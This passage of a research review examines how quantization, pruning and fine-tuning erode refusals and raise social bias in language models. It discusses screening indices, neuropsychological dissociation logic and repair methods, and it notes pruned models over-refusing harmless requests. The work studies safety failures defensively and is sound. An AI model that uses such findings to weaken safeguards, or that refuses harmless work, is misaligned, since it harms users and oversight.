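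Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for such changes in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They ran each model at five precisions, from 16 bits down to 3, on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. They used only questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown" and any consistent preference for the stereotyped choice is a sign of bias. Each model answered every question five times at each precision, at a temperature of 0.3, which gave 911,100 answers in all.

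The researchers then took the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype in five attempts, and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer after quantization. They also measured perplexity on a separate set of texts.

| Model and measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, newly stereotyped | – | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
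| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 4.77 | 4.78 | 4.79 | 4.96 | 6.09 |
| Mistral 7B, newly stereotyped | – | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B, perplexity | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.39 | 4.49 | 4.82 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, newly stereotyped | – | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, perplexity | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 8.13 |

Within each model, perplexity and stereotyping both get worse at the lowest precisions, so the two measures would correlate. But across models, a similar loss of quality came with very different amounts of new bias. Perplexity rose by about 10% in both Phi-3.5-mini at 4 bits and Mistral at 3 bits, while the share of newly stereotyped questions was 3.4% in Phi-3.5-mini and 17.7% in Mistral.

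Rath and Maliakkal conclude that standard quality metrics can't detect these changes. That is too strong at 3 bits, where perplexity rose by 10% to 83% and a reasonably strict check would have caught all three models. The 4-bit results are better evidence for their conclusion. They say in the abstract that perplexity rose by under 3% for every model at 4 bits, but the increases in their table are 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi. They also describe Mistral's 17.7% of new biases against a 10.2% rise in perplexity as a 173-fold disparity, but the ratio is 1.7. Like the asymmetry ratio, it compares different kinds of quantities.

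Some "new" biases would appear even without quantization. If a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question 5% of the time, five attempts will include none 77% of the time, and the next five may include one. The study didn't report a second 16-bit run to measure this effect. The 8-bit models are a fair substitute, since their perplexity barely changed, and their results suggest that chance contributes less than 1%.

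The published averages also suggest that most of the 3-bit changes are real. On the questions that had no stereotyped answers at 16 bits, the 3-bit Phi model chose the stereotype in 19.5% of its answers. Only 21.1% of those questions changed, so the model must have chosen the stereotype more than 90% of the time on the ones that did. If the changes were due to chance, most of the changed questions would have only one stereotyped answer in five.

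In contrast, among questions that already drew stereotyped answers at 16 bits, the average share of such answers fell from 0.96 to 0.71 at 3 bits. This offset part of the new bias, so the overall rate of stereotyped answers, averaged over the models, rose only from 17.5% to 24.2%.

In other data, opposite changes cancel out almost completely. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased on two sets of fixed-choice questions, and 21% did on a set of conversations. The 21% figure is less certain because it relies on Llama Guard, which overreported changes on two other free-text datasets.

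An unchanged average can also hide harm to particular groups. Across all the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, while biased answers about men rose by 7. Hua and colleagues found that answers were far more likely to change when the original model was unsure of them. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, while on most datasets fewer than 2% of the confident ones did. Mistral's refusals under cache compression may follow the same pattern, since nearly equal numbers of requests switched in each direction.

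A count of changed answers should be compared with the number expected by chance. *QuantiBias* (2026) makes this comparison for a 1-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one set of prompts, the share of answers endorsing a bias stayed flat, but 22.2% of prompts switched between having at least one endorsing answer and having none. Random sampling alone would be expected to switch 16.6%. The excess is statistically significant, but chance can account for most of the switching.

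Refusals are best reported as three numbers: how many requests the model stopped refusing after quantization, how many it started refusing, and how many switch between refusal and answer when the unquantized model runs twice.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

Kadadekar proposes a screening test that takes less work than a full safety evaluation, to decide which checkpoints need one. Models usually refuse with a stock phrase such as "I can't assist with", and in the audit those phrases became less uniform as models refused less often. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI) measures this loss of uniformity through changes in four features of a model's refusals. The weights below follow from the correlations that Banterhearts lists between each feature and the loss of refusals.

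| Feature | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening | 0.23 |
| Number of different openings relative to the number of refusals | 0.32 |
| Entropy of the openings, meaning how evenly refusals are spread among them | 0.18 |
| Average length of a refusal | 0.27 |

For each checkpoint, the method takes the absolute change in each feature from the baseline and rescales it so that the smallest change in the audit becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The index is the weighted sum of these rescaled changes. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or more counts as high risk. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

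With a cutoff of 0.10, RTSI flagged all ten hidden and near-hidden dangers for safety testing and left 23 of the 45 checkpoints in the low-risk group. The best single feature, the number of different openings, found nine of the ten with a low-risk group of the same size. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten starts at 72%, so even if the result is taken at face value, the screen could miss more than a quarter of such checkpoints.

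The test is also weak because the weights, the rescaling and the cutoff all came from the same 45 checkpoints. Kadadekar repeated the scoring with each checkpoint left out in turn and again found all ten. But this check used the same four features and cutoff, and other versions of the left-out model stayed in the data. *Technical Report 163*, a follow-up from the same research program, calls validation on the original matrix "partly tautological". In its own leave-one-out test, a checkpoint that had lost at least 5 points of refusals scored higher than one that hadn't in 84% of pairs. It leaves the more important test, on model families not used in the calibration, to future work.

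A much simpler rule does about as well on these data. If a team tested every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K checkpoint and skipped the rest, it would also catch all ten, with 22 checkpoints in the low-risk group instead of 23. This rule is fitted to the same data, but it requires no text from the model. If RTSI has an advantage, it would be on new models, where nobody has compared the two.

RTSI also saves less work than it seems to, because computing it requires the quantized model's answers to harmful prompts. A team that has those answers can count the refusals directly. Changes in wording might still give an earlier warning than the refusal count, as Banterhearts suggests, but the audit compares finished checkpoints and doesn't show which changes first.

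The index has a more serious problem when a model stops refusing altogether, because there are no refusals to analyse. Kadadekar found this when applying RTSI to published jailbreak results for two different models, one of which had refused 79 of 100 requests and the other none. The program flagged all four features as missing but still gave a score of 0.0, which falls in the low-risk group. Kadadekar treats the result as insufficient data. Anyone using the index should send a checkpoint to safety testing when features are missing, because a model with no refusals left needs it most.

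## What joint or separate failure shows about mechanisms inside a model

Broad damage to a model can make unrelated abilities fail at once, so a joint failure of quality and refusals does not by itself show that they depend on the same mechanism. Refusals can also fail alone even when they share a mechanism with ordinary answers, if safe behaviour depends on that mechanism more heavily. A failure of refusals alone therefore does not by itself show that they have a separate mechanism.

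Neuropsychologists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1950s, because they study how healthy minds work through people with brain injuries.

### Single and double dissociation

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes a patient known as HM who could no longer form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still repeat a short string of digits. This is a single dissociation, and the leading theory of the 1960s explained it easily. According to that theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, which HM had lost.

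Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then tested a patient, KF, with the opposite problem. KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. HM and KF form a double dissociation. Since the leading theory couldn't explain KF's normal learning, psychologists moved towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

Without a patient like KF, a difference in difficulty can explain the result. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare this to walking and running, which use the same parts of the body. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of those parts. Similarly, a model could still write good summaries but no longer refuse harmful requests because refusing is harder, even if both tasks use the same mechanisms.

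Joint failure is also weak evidence that quality and safety share a mechanism. Two separate brain systems can lie so close together that one injury usually damages both. Heavy quantization is broader than such an injury because it changes nearly every weight in the model, so quality and safety could fail together even if they depend on separate mechanisms.

The two-by-two table for Kadadekar's audit, based on phrase-matching counts, shows a single dissociation, with 11 checkpoints where only safety failed and none where only quality failed.

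### When one resource looks like two mechanisms

Even a double dissociation can mislead. Davies explains an argument from Shallice's 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, that two levels of damage to one system can imitate it. Suppose a model's quality declines steadily with dose while its refusals hold and then collapse:

| Checkpoint | Quality | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Dose 4 | 60 | 100 |
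| Dose 5 | 50 | 10 |

Refusals appear less damaged than quality at dose 4 but more damaged at dose 5. Both could still depend on one resource that shrinks as the dose rises, a pattern Shallice called a *resource artefact*. The sign of this is that the dose 5 checkpoint is worse than the dose 4 checkpoint on both metrics.

Ruling out a resource artefact requires a *crossover*, in which one checkpoint has better quality than another but worse safety. If quality and safety both depend on one resource, and losing some of it never improves either, then the checkpoint with more of it can't do worse on either.

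Kadadekar's audit contains a crossover. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 18 points higher on BERTScore than the Q2_K version, but its refusal rate was 11 points lower by phrase matching and 42 points lower by the judge's labels. This isn't clean evidence of two mechanisms, because the two checkpoints ran in different software and the judge may have counted broken text at Q2_K as refusals. The assumption that damage never helps is also doubtful for refusals, since some models refuse more after being damaged.

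### Double dissociation without separate parts

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, raised a deeper objection using a small neural network that pronounces written words through their meaning. The network had no separate components for abstract and concrete words. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage to another mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones. But random damage to either set could produce either result, so a researcher who studied only two damaged networks might have inferred two modules that didn't exist.

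Kadadekar's audit of quantized models has no repeat copies of a model made with the same method, so a striking difference between two checkpoints may come partly from chance.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that Plaut's result is less damaging than it sounds. In Bullinaria's simulations, large networks that spread their knowledge over many units produced only single dissociations, once the analysis controlled for how common and regular the words were. Very small networks can produce double dissociations because one neuron may matter enough to act as a module. Bullinaria considers the disagreement with Plaut more about terminology than results.

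Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms only when they are the best available explanation, as with evidence in any other science. A single dissociation can be useful on the same terms, and Chater points out that it can rule out whole classes of theory that can't reproduce it. If refusals collapse while general ability really stays intact, the model doesn't have to contain a separate safety module, but loss of general ability can't be the cause.

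### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Quantization damages a model indiscriminately. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead tried to damage one ability and spare the others. They estimated how much each weight helps a model write harmful answers, selected the most important weights, excluded any that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions, and set those left in the selection to zero.

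Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) made answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen models much less harmful, even under attacks that normally get past refusals. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code largely held up. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

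Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect, nor did removing the weights ranked just below the selected ones. A more serious worry is that a method designed to find separable weights might find them for any ability. Orgad and colleagues tried the method on factual knowledge, which they could not remove as selectively. The separation is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the search, though one comparison doesn't show that producing harmful answers is the only ability that can be separated this way.

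The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which gives incoherent answers a zero, so a low score does not by itself show that a model refused. When the researchers also disabled the pruned models' refusals, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. They had lost the ability to write a usable harmful answer rather than become more likely to refuse. The loss is still selective, because the same models did well on most other tasks.

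Orgad and colleagues also report a double dissociation between harmful answers and refusals. Pruning the weights for either one left the other largely intact. Models that could no longer write harmful answers could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so the pruning can't have erased most of the underlying knowledge.

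Although these weights are necessary for harmful answers, they are not sufficient, since the model collapses when all its other weights are set to zero. They also don't account for all unsafe behaviour. Some models become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. Removing the harmful-answer weights before that training didn't prevent the misalignment, but removing a different set reduced it. If different kinds of unsafe behaviour depend on different weights, there is no reason to expect every safety metric to change with quality in the same way.

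### Coupling as the shape of a pruning curve

To compare models, Orgad and colleagues varied the share of weights they pruned and plotted utility against harmfulness. Utility was accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each pruning level gives one point, and the curve through the points shows how much utility the model loses for each reduction in harm. Two invented models illustrate the extremes:

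| Pruning | Entangled model (utility, harm) | Separable model (utility, harm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |
| Light | 60, 62 | 69, 40 |
| Moderate | 50, 44 | 67, 15 |
| Heavy | 40, 26 | 62, 8 |
| Very heavy | 30, 8 | 50, 5 |

Halving harm lowers utility by about 22 points in the entangled model and 1 point in the separable one. A correlation would partly hide this difference. If safety is 100 minus harm, r between quality and safety is −1 for the entangled model and −0.68 for the separable one, so both look like a trade-off. The useful part of the curve is the bend, where harm has already fallen but utility has not.

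The versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B with alignment training had a much sharper bend than those with only pretraining. The researchers also followed OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. Its harmful answers became gradually more separable, especially once training taught it to prefer good answers over bad ones. Before that stage, most of the separation disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit alignment training, showed no separation with refusals disabled.

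Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. If alignment is responsible, coupling depends partly on how developers trained a model and could differ between two models with the same architecture. A correlation from one model family would then be even less useful for predicting another. These curves also describe only targeted damage, and weights that a search can separate may still fail together under quantization, which doesn't target particular weights.

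### A hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning is a less artificial test. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave chat models extra safety training until the models produced no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. For comparison, they trained other copies to answer science questions (SciQ) or recall news articles (MUSE-News), and fine-tuned those on the same kind of data.

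| Measure, before and after 100 examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, after training on 256 safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| MMLU accuracy of the same model | 66.5% → 52.5% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| SciQ accuracy of the science copy | 90.9% → 77.4% | 96.1% → 91.4% |
| MUSE-News score of the news copy | 46.2 → 39.8 | 39.4 → 37.9 |

Even with about 10,000 safety examples instead of 256, the share of unsafe responses reached 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen. Safety declined more than either of the other learned abilities.

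Qwen comes close to a single dissociation, but Llama does not. Random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, gives about 25%. Llama lost a third of its score above that level, while Qwen lost 6%. The MMLU scores are also better to compare with the safety scores because both come from the same checkpoints, while the science and news scores come from separate copies.

After 5,000 harmless examples, the same Llama model scored 30.6% on MMLU, not far above guessing, and 74.8% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Safety failed before quality did. Separate mechanisms could produce that order, but so could a single mechanism that must work better for refusals than for quality, or the nested basins described earlier.

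Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. In the last layer, one measure of how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. The ease of repair is stronger evidence for this. Ten safety examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0%, and starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut it from 85.7% to 34.9% in Llama. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept some of that knowledge.

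In another experiment, they copied the internal state of the safe model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words over compliance words at the start of the answer. This is weak evidence of where in the model the damage occurred. Only a final normalization and the conversion to word scores come after that layer, so copying its state should transfer almost the whole output regardless of the damage's location.

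### Repair as a second test

Repairing a damaged model is another way to test whether two abilities share a mechanism. If a repair aimed at one ability leaves the other unchanged, the damage to the two was at least partly separate. If both recover, they may share a mechanism, or the repair may have undone all the damage.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for repairing safety in quantized models. The method gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights estimated to matter most for safety, to avoid disturbing the model's other abilities.

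Their cleanest experiment, which involved no training, quantized Llama 2 7B to 4 bits with AWQ but kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Under one sampling setting, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time on the original model, 42.4% on the ordinary AWQ version and 25.0% on the protected version. Their scores on MT-Bench, which rates chat answers out of 10, were 6.65, 6.51 and 6.52. Protecting the weights recovered all the lost safety but almost none of the lost quality, which suggests that the two losses came from different weights.

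However, there was very little quality to recover, and the protected weights may not have been a small group. By default, the study treats 60% of weights as safety-critical. If that applied here, the protected model averaged about 11 bits per weight, not 4. A fair control would keep the same share of weights at 16 bits but choose them at random.

When the researchers did train the quantized model, quality and safety improved together:

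| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |

The correlation between MT-Bench and safety in this table is 0.85. Both metrics depend on how many weights the repair updates, so this correlation has the same weakness as one between two degradation curves. The final MT-Bench score was also above the original model's 6.65, so the training did more than undo the damage from quantization.

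In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) present a method for repairing fine-tuned models that uses no safety data. It takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's and breaks each matrix of differences into independent patterns, ranked by size. It keeps the large patterns, on the theory that they carry the new skill, and discards the small ones as noise. They evaluated the method on general abilities, then checked how it affected safety.

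The repair also restored most of the lost safety. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the same fine-tuning lowered this share from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen on WikiQA, a set of factual questions, instead raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%.

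Abro and Tahir's results are evidence that the same small weight changes damaged both ability and safety. Their suggestion that the recovery of both reflects one mechanism seems too strong. The repair removes part of the fine-tuning from many weight matrices at once, so it could restore several unrelated abilities, just as broad damage can destroy them.

One of their own models also provides evidence against a single mechanism. Fine-tuning Qwen on medical questions cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 95.0% to 99.5%. Guo and colleagues found nearly the reverse in another Qwen model, whose refusals fell sharply while it kept most of its general knowledge. These results resemble a double dissociation, but they come from different models and tests, and the math score of 1.1% could be partly due to answers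 in the wrong format.

### Looking inside quantized models

If quantization damages a specific safety mechanism, measurements of a model's internal activity might reveal it. Kadadekar examined 17 checkpoints from the audit, six unquantized and 11 in AWQ or GPTQ format. One measurement was the *refusal direction*, the direction in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. In every quantized checkpoint, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original (1 means the directions are identical), a difference of at most 14 degrees.

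The direction therefore persisted even in the Llama checkpoint whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. This fits the idea that a model can keep its internal signal after that signal stops affecting its behavior. But cosine similarity doesn't measure strength, so a much weaker signal in the same direction would also score close to 1.

Kadadekar also found that quantization error was 1.39 times as large in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts as in other neurons. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). But neurons with large responses may also have larger weights, which rounding could affect more regardless of what the neurons do. Comparing them with neurons important for some other ability would help settle this.

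Neither measurement picked out the hidden-danger checkpoints, and neither did two others, one based on the model's uncertainty about its first word and the other on its confidence. Even a perfect measure of damage to refusals could not separate these checkpoints from the rest, because all 11 quantized checkpoints lost at least 10 points of refusals by phrase matching, and the seven hidden dangers differ from the other four only because their BERTScore held up. Testing whether the internal damage grows with the number of refusals lost would be more informative, although with 11 checkpoints a correlation must be beyond about ±0.60 to be significant.

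*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measured whether quantized models still recognize harmful prompts. Before a model begins its answer, the method estimates which words the model is closest to producing at each layer and counts those related to safety, such as words for risk or illegality. The recognition score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless prompt that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means no recognition, and 1 means perfect separation.

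| Model | Recognition, 16-bit → 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

At 8 bits, recognition barely changed in any model. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only in Qwen3-1.7B, whose harmful answers did not increase. The Qwen3-4B version with extra safety training had excellent recognition but still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. Some of that gap may be grading error, because this model tends to call a request illegal and then suggest a safer alternative, which the grader can misclassify as harmful help.

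Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of quantized models is a greater willingness to comply with dangerous requests. They base this on internal counts of compliance words, which shifted towards the harmful prompts in several 4-bit models. Their behavioural results don't support this conclusion, because the share of harmful answers did not rise at 4 bits in any of the six models. The internal shift might still matter under stronger attacks, but they describe their measures as correlational. Only an experiment that changes the internal signal could show that it controls the answers.

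### Damaged models are in abnormal states

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of five models with about a billion parameters each and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention layers, which move information between words, produced a different mix of symptoms from damage to feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately. The two kinds of damage caused similar numbers of symptoms overall, so a single quality score could have missed the difference.

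Roll and colleagues treat a pattern of symptoms as a stress test of the whole system and don't conclude that each part normally performs the function that its removal disrupts. Zeroing weights can put a model into internal states that never occurred in training, and the remaining parts may respond in ways they never would in an intact model. Replacing weights with average values gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on zeroing specifically, although a model with averaged weights is abnormal too.

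The same caution applies to a 2-bit model that stops refusing. The failure affects anyone who uses that checkpoint, but it is only indirect evidence about how refusal works in the original model.
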